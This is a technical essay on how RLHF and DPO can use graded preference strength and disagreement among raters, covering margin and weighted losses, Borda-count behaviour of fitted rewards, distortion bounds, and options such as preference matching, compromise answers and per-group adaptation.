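Both methods carry over to DPO, with βh in place of d. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) did this for margins in DPO with an offset. The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), these scores come from a reward model.

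The table shows the losses for a pair graded "much better". The strength of the push on the gap is in brackets.

| Predicted gap d | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

In the second row, the model ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of 1, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions. But the update depends on the slope of the loss, and the slopes here are similar, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the weighted loss. Both updates widen the gap in the right direction.

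The methods differ more in the other rows. When the model has the pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the weighted loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00, and the weighted push is nearly three times as strong. When the gap has already reached 3, the margin still produces a push of 0.50, while the weighted push has almost vanished. Weighting therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes, while a margin keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign.

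Neither method treats the grade as a probability. With a margin or a weight, a single "slightly better" label can increase the reward gap without limit, as a hard label can, whereas a label of 0.7 sets a finite target for the gap.

The margin formula doesn't give probabilities that add up to 1. With a margin of 1 and equal scores, it gives each response a 27% chance of winning and leaves 46% unassigned. In the Rao-Kupper model of ties, that remainder would be the chance of a tie, but that model fixes its threshold before anyone judges the pair, while a graded margin depends on the rater's answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, which also uses graded margins, says that its losses are not likelihoods for the grades.

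IPO fits this view more naturally because its target gap for a label p is proportional to 2p − 1. A "slightly better" coded as 0.7 therefore gets 40% of the gap for a full win. A developer who wants finite gaps proportional to the strength of preference could choose fractions that produce them, without adding a margin or weight.

### Grades in reward models

Llama 2's reward models were most accurate on pairs labelled "significantly better", and their accuracy fell steadily as the responses became more similar. The Llama 2 report argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. Meta also compared reward models trained with and without margins. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to separate.

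The Llama 3 team removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. One likely reason is that a large dataset contains many pairs of each kind. If raters nearly always reject answers like C but often split over pairs like A and B, ordinary training already produces a larger gap for pairs that include an answer like C, and the grades add little.

A smaller experiment by Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), reported in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, also found a modest gain. They had GPT-4 grade some of Anthropic's pairs on a four-level scale and used the grades as margins. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set. GPT-4 was grading choices that human raters had made, so these margins don't measure how strongly those raters felt.

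In the most closely matched comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The scores are percentages.

| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

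In the first row, the margin left the average unchanged, but accuracy on safety questions rose from 90.5% to 94.6% and accuracy on reasoning fell from 97.9% to 94.8%. In the second row, the starting model scored 93.0% before it was trained on any comparisons, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

Weighting has a consistent but small advantage, which is hard to judge because of how the results were selected. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and several saved versions of the model, then reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. When they started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the ordinary loss did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so an even higher one might have narrowed the difference in the first row.

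Removing contested pairs mattered about as much as using the grades. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs whose grades varied widely, the best weighted model fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every rater's grade instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%. Weighting may also help for a reason unrelated to how much better one response is. Wang and colleagues point out that raters probably make more errors on close pairs, so a loss that emphasises strong preferences is less affected by those errors.

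### Grades in DPO

The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 40.4% for ordinary DPO, 41.1% with margins and 41.0% with weights, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, all three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%. These differences are well within the margin of error, though Wang and colleagues regard the weighted version as the best and take this as evidence for modelling preference strength.

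Their strongest chat model came from reinforcement learning with the weighted reward model and scored 57.6% and 85.0% on the same tests. We can't tell from these scores how much the grades helped, because this model also learned from its own new responses during training, while the DPO models learned only from a fixed set of pairs.

Chittepu and colleagues avoid the rating scale altogether. They show a judge two preferences, such as A over B and D over E, where the second pair can answer a different question, and ask which preference is stronger. If A over B is stronger, A's lead over B should be larger than D's lead over E. Training uses the current gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

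loss = −ln σ(gap of stronger pair − gap of weaker pair).

Training updates only the stronger pair's gap. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss could otherwise explode.

When the method matches preferences at random, it also weights them. It uses twice as many matches as preferences, so each preference appears in four matches on average. The strongest preference wins all of its matches and gets about four updates, a middling one gets about two, and the weakest gets none. These counts depend on the order of the preferences, not on any assumed distance between them.

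They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, using differences between AI-assigned quality scores to decide which preferences were stronger. They then used a reward model, UltraRM, to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Use of strength | Win rate over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Same margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% |
| Loss weighted by score difference | 53.7% |
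| Margin equal to score difference | 61.3% |
| Margin from comparing preferences | 62.4% |

Here margins did much better than weights, the reverse of the RewardBench result, but the two findings concern different abilities. Chittepu and colleagues also tested how accurately the models predicted preferences, and the weighted version scored 72.1% and the version with score margins 71.9%. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, weighting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 64.0% and margins lowered it to 61.3%, yet the margin version wrote better answers according to UltraRM. Weights seem to help a model more with ranking responses and margins with writing them, although Wang and colleagues' DPO models showed no such difference.

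A margin of 1 on every pair contains no information about strength, yet it won 54.9% of comparisons. Some of the benefit of margins therefore comes from requiring larger gaps. The rest seems to depend on strength, because win rates fell when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the judgements about which preference was stronger with random ones.

The models' gaps still measured strength poorly. Chittepu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each model's gaps and the score differences on test pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings were identical. It was 0.30 for ordinary DPO, 0.35 with score margins and 0.37 with their own method.

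In the 5,000-pair experiment, GPT-4.1 decided which of two preferences was stronger. It agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75% of the time, and the resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 62.2% of comparisons. No human raters took part, so the experiments don't show how well people can make these judgements. A person would also have to read four responses instead of two.

The uncertainty-normalized method, from September 2026, combines grades with an adjustment for each prompt. It gives the three grades margins of 1, 2 and 3 and divides what remains by a scale q:

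loss = −ln σ((βh − m) / q).

A small network predicts q, a value between 0.5 and 2, from the prompt. To train it, the researchers train five temporary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each policy's gaps on the remaining fifth exceed or fall short of the margins. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive near the margin. The full version also averages the log-probability ratios over each response's tokens, so long answers don't produce large gaps merely because of their length.

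They trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3 and compared its answers with those of an ordinary DPO model. The full method won 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts, which the researchers had used to choose among versions, and 65.3% on another 800. Most of this advantage seems to come from the additions and not from the grades. On the 800 prompts, the results were:

| Method | Win rate over ordinary DPO |
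|---|---|
| Grade margins alone | 54.8% |
| Grade margins with length averaging | 56.6% |
| SimPO, which ignores grades | 58.9% |
| Full method | 65.3% |

SimPO uses length averaging, the same margin for every pair, and no reference policy. With a 1-billion-parameter model, grade margins alone had a win rate of 50.6%, indistinguishable from ordinary DPO. Turning the grades into probabilities, as Kim and colleagues do, had a win rate of 45.8% with the larger model. The full method was tested without its learned scale but never without the grades, so we can't tell how much the grades contribute to its 65.3% win rate.

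The judge in these tests was another reward model, Skywork, so a win means Skywork gave the answer a higher score. Each main result also comes from a single training run. The full method still beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where their length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers were 21.6% and 16.4%. Grade margins alone scored 15.7%, slightly below DPO.

### Whether the steps are equal

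Raters' verbal grades have to be converted to numbers before they can be used as margins or weights. Using 1, 2 and 3 assumes that "much better" is three times as large a difference as "slightly better". Nvidia's definitions make this doubtful, because the lowest grade covers matters of taste and the highest covers an answer that is wrong. Few users would accept one false answer in return for three slightly better-formatted ones. The scale also stops at 3, so an answer that misexplains the colour of the sky and one that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would lose by the same amount.

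There is some evidence that grades reflect how much better a response is. In Wang and colleagues' data, the final grade had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point, and 93% of the strongest preferences went with a difference of three or four points. But the same raters supplied both numbers, and they rated the responses just before comparing them. The correlation shows that raters' grades were consistent with their own ratings. It doesn't show whether the points on the helpfulness scale are equally far apart.

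If grades are equal steps, they should add up. When A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than a third response, A should be two steps better than the third response. Developers could test this with grades for all three pairs. The uncertainty-normalized paper reports that its training data has one such closed loop of comparisons among HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts and none in HelpSteer2. Almost every prompt has only one pair of responses, so the existing data can't show whether the grades add up.

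Defenders of grades can reply that using hard labels also involves an assumption about the steps, because it means treating "slightly better" and "much better" as identical. That is harder to believe than a ratio of one to three. This is a good argument for using increasing numbers, but not for 1, 2 and 3 in particular. Developers can tune the numbers like any other setting, or compare preferences by strength and use only their order.

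### Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters choose "much better" readily and others almost never do. Under the weighted loss, a rater who always uses the top grade has three times the influence of one who always uses the bottom grade, even if the two feel equally strongly about every pair.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw grades and rose to 0.88 after they kept the three most similar grades and removed contested pairs. Part of that increase is automatic, because the procedure selects grades that are close together.

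Written definitions and averaging can reduce these differences. Developers who know which rater supplied each grade could also divide it by that rater's average, so that a habitual "much better" counts for less. But this would wrongly reduce the grades of a rater who had received more lopsided pairs. Asking one rater which of two preferences is stronger avoids the problem, because only her relative judgement matters.

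### The size of a margin

A margin also has to be in the same units as the model's scores, which have no fixed range. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises ordinary reward models for producing unbounded scores that are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, for example, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A margin of 3 matters a great deal when typical gaps are near 1, but once a gap reaches 10, the push to widen it is below 0.001 with or without the margin.

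In DPO, the margin's effect also depends on β. The uncertainty-normalized experiments without length averaging use β = 0.05, so a grade of 3 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 60, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 10²⁶. Responses in HelpSteer3 are typically about 365 tokens long, so this gap is only about 0.16 per token. A two-sentence answer would need a much larger gap per token to reach the same margin, which is one reason for averaging over tokens.

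If "slightly better" always meant the same amount of reward, grades could set the unit of reward, which comparisons alone leave undetermined. But "slightly better" might instead mean an amount that is large relative to how erratic people's choices are on a particular prompt. The paper tests both interpretations. With q = 2, the threshold βh for "slightly better" is 1 if the margin is in units of reward and 2 if it is in units of noise. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the reward version did better on 400 prompts and the noise version did better on 800, so the results don't favour either interpretation.

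Developers can tune the size of the margin, but a value that works for one model and dataset may not suit another. In a test on 224 HelpSteer2 prompts, models trained with margins at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the usual size won 54.5%, 60.3% and 54.2% of comparisons with DPO. Each figure is uncertain by about six points, so the apparent peak at the usual size could be chance.

Weights have an advantage over margins because they don't depend on the unit of reward, though using them still requires a ratio between the grades. Training a reward model to predict each response's rating directly also gives meaningful units. Wang and colleagues' model for predicting helpfulness from 0 to 4 scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the weighted model trained only on comparisons. Its scores stay close to that range, so a difference of one has a definite meaning on the raters' scale.

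### Seven mild preferences and three strong ones

Suppose seven raters call A slightly better than B, while the three who want to read about sunsets call B much better than A. The vote share for A is still 0.7. If each rater's grade enters training separately, the best score gap differs greatly among the three losses.

| Loss | All ten say "slightly better" | The three who prefer B say "much better" |
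|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Margin | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Weight | 0.85 | −0.25 |

The margin loss exaggerates the majority's preference in both cases and hardly responds when the minority feels strongly, because the push from one vote can't exceed 1, however large its margin. The weighted loss counts the three strong preferences as nine votes against seven, so B wins. In DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference that gives the two answers equal probability, the policy would then produce B about 92% of the time. With the ordinary loss, it would produce A 99.98% of the time.

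Wang and colleagues' averaging keeps such conflicts out of the training data, so their results don't show which outcome users would prefer. The weighted result is reasonable if the three would lose a lot by getting the short answer and the seven would lose little by getting the long one. Weighting by grade also assumes that one person's "much better" means about as much as another's, which the grades alone can't establish. Raters who know that "much better" triples their influence also have a reason to exaggerate.

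## The view that a fraction counts people who differ

When 0.7 is a vote share, it describes the group of raters rather than any individual rater. The seven who prefer the short sky answer, A, and the three who prefer the long one, B, may all be completely certain of their preference.

One reason to read a label of 0.7 as the share of people who prefer A is that a chatbot's users differ too. A model that predicts 0.7 is accurate for a rater picked at random, but a model that learned something about the user could predict that user's choice much better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues build this reading into IPO, where the preference probability is an average over people who each always give the same verdict on a given pair.

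### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity. They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks responses by Borda score, the average probability of winning against the other responses. The Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule, so a developer who fits one reward model to many people's choices is in effect using that rule to combine their preferences, usually without having chosen it.

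The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common. It also assumes that each response has its own freely adjustable score and that a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof still works if some opponents are more common than others, with the average weighted by how often each one appears.

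Real reward models share parameters between responses, so the result can fail for them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

IPO is designed to optimize Borda scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows their order: the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability. Given the same comparisons, the two methods therefore raise the same response most, but by different amounts.

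### A third answer can change the winner

Suppose 60% of people like short answers and 40% like detail, and add a third sky answer, C, that runs to ten paragraphs. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C. The second group ranks them B, C, A. A beats B with probability 0.6 and beats C with probability 0.6, while everyone prefers B to C. The Borda scores are

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7
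- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

so B comes first, although a majority prefers A to it. The table shows the best policies if the reference gives all the compared answers equal probability and every pair is equally common.

| Answers compared | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 98%, B 2% | A 73%, B 27% |
| A, B and C | A 5%, B 95% | A 33%, B 65%, C 2% |

B is a defensible choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly accepted answers over those backed by a narrower majority. The reason for the switch is harder to defend. C is nobody's favourite and the policy almost never produces it, yet its presence in the data determines whether A or B wins. If A and B are equally common, B wins as soon as C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. That share depends on what the sampling model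 writes. A model that tends to write long essays will produce many near-copies of C, and each copy counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity between answers.

A developer who takes the majority vote on each pair before training gets a different winner again. A comes first because it beats both of its rivals. Ranking responses by how many others they beat is called the Copeland rule.

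Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another known weakness of the Borda count, that voters can gain by misreporting. In the example, people who want A could exaggerate, even without a grading scale, by claiming to prefer the ten-paragraph essay to B. If just over a third of them did so, B's score would drop below 0.6 and A would win.

Shirali and colleagues tested how much rankings based on real opinions depend on the choice of opponents, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then varied how often the options served as opponents. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. These are survey options, not chatbot answers, but the share is large enough to treat the sampling of responses as a decision about whose preferences prevail.

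### Opposite populations with the same label

A vote share also omits how much each answer matters to the people who prefer it. Suppose users' satisfaction, or utility, runs from 0 to 1. In one population, the 70% who prefer A value it at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 30% value B at 0.9 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B. In a second population, the majority values A at 0.9, the minority values B at 0.1, and each group still values the other answer at 0. The averages are then 0.63 for A and 0.03 for B. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, both populations produce a label of 0.7.

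Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to pay for college.

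No training method can repair this from the comparisons alone. The two populations above produce the same data, so a given method produces the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons of every pair don't determine which responses have higher average utility.

The Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary variation in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions vary far more about an answer that mentions the grant than about one that doesn't.

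Average utility is one possible target. *The Sign Estimator (2025)* supports it with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles and society's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Someone who thinks the worst-off users deserve extra weight would reject this target.

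### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It defines distortion as the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

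In the paper's model, a user's choices are noisy but reflect how strongly the user prefers one response to the other. A user who values two responses at u and v picks the first with probability σ(k(u − v)), where k sets how closely choices follow utilities. (The paper writes k as β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β.) People who care little therefore split almost evenly, and their votes partly cancel. But the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. At k = 5, a difference of 0.1 raises the probability that a user picks the preferred response from 50% to 62%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 99%. A preference ten times as strong therefore has only about four times the effect on the vote.

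Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on every method. In a version with k = 5, about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The passionate minority and the mild majority balance, so every response wins half its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 and the rest have 0.08, but if each user supplies one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes it. The general limit is

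distortion ≥ (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.5 at k = 5 and approaches k/2 as k grows.

RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. With no KL constraint, their distortion is at least about k for large k, and at most the square of the limit above. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially. Suppose k = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. One user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats it slightly more often, 2.45 times in 10,000 against 2.23 for a. If almost all comparisons involve c, the fitted score of b ends up above that of a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, the KL constraint keeps the trained policy from producing it either. Between a and b, the trained policy then favors b, whose average utility is 0.0002, 500 times lower than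 a's 0.1.

The example needs an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. For b to outscore a, c has to appear in the comparisons roughly 21,000 times as often as either of them, even though the reference policy hardly ever writes c. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), identify this mismatch as the cause. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They show that in a representative case, the distortion of RLHF with reward clipping, which confines scores to a fixed range, grows roughly as kB. B is a bound on the log ratio between how often responses appear in the comparisons and how often the reference policy writes them. When the two distributions match, clipped RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. When they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme,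 according to the paper's summary.

I find the reply persuasive about the exponential loss. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of their own reference model's responses instead of reusing a dataset of other models' answers. The k/2 limit still applies, because it comes from the labels.

### Whether one policy can serve the average user

Shirali and colleagues ask whether a loss like DPO's could train a policy for average utility if developers knew more about the raters. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and look for a single policy that suits everyone as well as possible. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a well-defined target, because comparisons reveal a person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change how responses rank by average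 reward, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off type. Among the weighted sums, they take the plain average as the natural choice.

DPO can miss this target by favoring mediocre responses. In one example, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet the medium one has the highest Borda score.

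The reversal is very slight. Medium beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, so with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO raises its probability from 33% to 36%. The ideal policy would produce it less than 2% of the time. DPO's main failure here is that it barely changes the policy, because strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

Anonymous labels aren't enough to fix this, but just knowing which labels came from the same person helps, because joint choices show how much people differ about a pair. Shirali and colleagues use an estimate of that variance to correct the probability in DPO's loss. In a simulation with three types, plain DPO favoured a compromise near the middle, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

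If a representative of every type labels every pair, the average reward difference can be recovered exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. If d is one type's reward difference between two responses, the chance that all types choose the first response is the product of their σ(d) terms, and the chance that all choose the second is the product of their σ(−d) terms. Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, the ratio of the two chances is e raised to the sum of the differences, and that sum determines the average. For medium against short, the differences are 1, −3 and 1, which sum to −1. Unanimous labels therefore favour short by 2.7 to 1, although the overall vote slightly favours medium.

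The three types agree in only 9% of cases, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this form that finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which types disagree. If types have completely firm, opposing tastes, as in the sky example, they never agree, so the method learns nothing about that pair.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, relabelled by three artificial types of rater that liked long, short or medium-length text. For the unanimous-label version, they redrew the types' choices on each pair until all three agreed. This is easy in a simulation, but human raters would have to judge the same pair many times. The ordinary DPO model's ranking matched the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous-label version's matched on 71.7%. In practice, they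 recommend training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabelling the data with the average, and then running DPO as usual.

### Four responses to a 70–30 split

A developer who accepts that 0.7 describes a divided public still has to decide what the chatbot should do. It could always give A, give A 70% of the time, give a compromise answer, or adapt to each user. The table gives the average utility of each policy in the two populations described earlier. The compromise is assumed to give everyone 80% of the utility of their favourite answer, and might be the short explanation followed by an offer to say more.

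| Policy | Minority cares more | Majority cares more |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Compromise | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Each user's favourite | 0.34 | 0.66 |

### Always answering A

If everyone must get the same answer, A disappoints the fewest people. DPO with a small β gives almost everyone A. Nash learning from human feedback favors the majority's choice by design. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's, rather than scoring responses individually. With no KL penalty, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative gets all the probability.

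Nash learning avoids the problem with the ten-paragraph essay, because A beats both B and C and so wins whether or not C is present. If preferences form a cycle, it spreads probability over the responses in the cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion equals the k/2 limit for any sampling of pairs and any KL constraint, so no method that uses one comparison per user has a better worst-case guarantee. On an isolated pair, though, it gives the same gap as IPO, which is 2 for a label of 0.7 with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1.

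The objection to always answering A is that a majority of 51% has the same effect as a majority of 99%. In the table, when the minority cares more, always answering A gives users about a quarter of what B would have given them. The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't prevent this, because it relies on people wavering between answers when they care little, and the people in the table never waver.

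MixDPO seems at first to address differences between people, but it also ends up favouring A. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace DPO's fixed β with a distribution of values, some for raters who respond sharply to quality and some for raters who hardly respond. The loss becomes

−ln E[σ(βh)],

where E is the average over that distribution, which training adjusts along with the policy. Every β is positive, so every rater leans the same way and differs only in how strongly. The three people who want the long sky answer count as insensitive judges who happened to choose it. If half of the raters have β = 0.02 and half have 0.18, a label of 0.7 calls for a gap of 9.7, compared with 8.47 when everyone has the average value of 0.1. Allowing for this kind of variety pushes the policy further towards A. Imai and colleagues state the limitation themselves, saying that they model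 differences in strength and leave out differences in direction.

MixDPO does better than DPO on some datasets. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from more than 1,500 people with varied values, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO beat its starting point in 51.1% of comparisons. MixDPO reached 59.6% with a log-normal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the log-normal version gained two points over DPO, but the gamma version lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%. GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons. MixDPO also changed the average β during training, whereas DPO kept β at 0.1, so part of the gain may come from a better average β and not from modelling variety. MixDPO also increased the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses across demographic groups. This is encouraging, but a larger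 average gap can come from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

### Answering A 70% of the time

Under preference matching, a policy should produce responses in proportion to people's preferences. One way to achieve this is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. A policy that maximises its average score plus its entropy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's score. A label of 0.7 then leads to odds of 7 to 3 between the two responses. DPO gives the same odds when β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

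Matching is meant to solve what Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse, in which optimisation concentrates probability on a few responses and amplifies majority views. Matching keeps minority answers available. A user who wants the long answer and presses "regenerate" will see it within five attempts 83% of the time, but will never see it if the model always gives A. This variety is useful in itself for poems or business names, where people want several ideas.

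For a single question, matching is harder to justify. Its average utility always lies between those of the two answers, so it can never beat the better one, and when users' preferences are firm and equally strong, it disappoints more of them than always giving A does. But matching limits the possible loss when the developers don't know which users care more. Always giving A could then produce an average utility 3.9 times lower than B's, while the worst shortfall from matching in the table's two populations is a factor of 2.1.

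Matching the odds between two particular texts also doesn't make a model match the shares of two kinds of answer. If the model can write the long explanation in ten equally good ways and the short one in only one, and it is 7 to 3 more likely to write the short one than any given long version, it will give the short answer 7 times in 37, or 19% of the time.

A more coherent version, which Halpern and colleagues survey, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the vote shares. Each model represents a consistent point of view, and the system samples one to decide how to respond. A user then gets coherent answers, because the system doesn't sample a new model for each sentence.

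### Looking for a compromise

Distributional preference learning can steer a policy towards compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A label of 0.7 makes the fraction in brackets 0.52. The means could be 0.52 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 1.57 apart with a combined spread of 3, so the model has to learn the spread from how each response does against many others. A policy can then avoid risk by maximising a low percentile of the distribution, which favours responses that hardly anyone dislikes.

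One test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The training data did not show which criterion each rater used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. For a distributional model, the rate was 32.1% using its average score, but only 13.4% using the lowest percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

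Avoiding risk works well there because the low scores come from people warning about harm. Where people have different tastes, the same rule penalises anything that some love and others dislike, and the chatbot may become bland. The rule also works only if a compromise exists. An offer to say more is one for the sky question, but a poem that half rhymes can't satisfy both a user who wants a rhyming poem and one who wants free verse.

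Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each response doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose a system takes two steps, and half of the people like each one. Everyone could like exactly one step, or half the people could like both and the other half neither. The distributions are the same in both cases, but only the first outcome is fair. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a model is trained on single responses. For longer tasks, they learn a set of policies, each satisfying a different combination of compatible preferences, and a system can later choose the one that suits the user.

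### Adapting to the user

Adapting is the only policy in the table that does best in both populations, because it gives each person the answer they want, so there is no need to weigh one person's loss against another's. If preferences are firm and equally strong, even imperfect guesses about which answer each user wants disappoint fewer people than always giving A, provided more than 70% of the guesses are right.

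Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped raters of Reddit summaries by their preferences and trained a reward model for each group, which raised win rates. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use groups that developers name in advance and can recognise from account settings or past conversations. A user may belong to several groups. Their method adapts Nash learning so that, within every group, no fixed mix of responses would be much more popular than the trained policy. It needs only one comparison per user, and the total number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

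Every group gets the k/2 guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL constraint allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated choice per person and measuring utility from held-out ratings. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the utility of its best single mix instead of 78%.

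These gains depend on groups that predict users' preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that adapting can't improve the worst case when the model's information about users is unrelated to their preferences. A person's age or country may be a poor predictor of whether she wants to read about sunsets, and asking her would work better.

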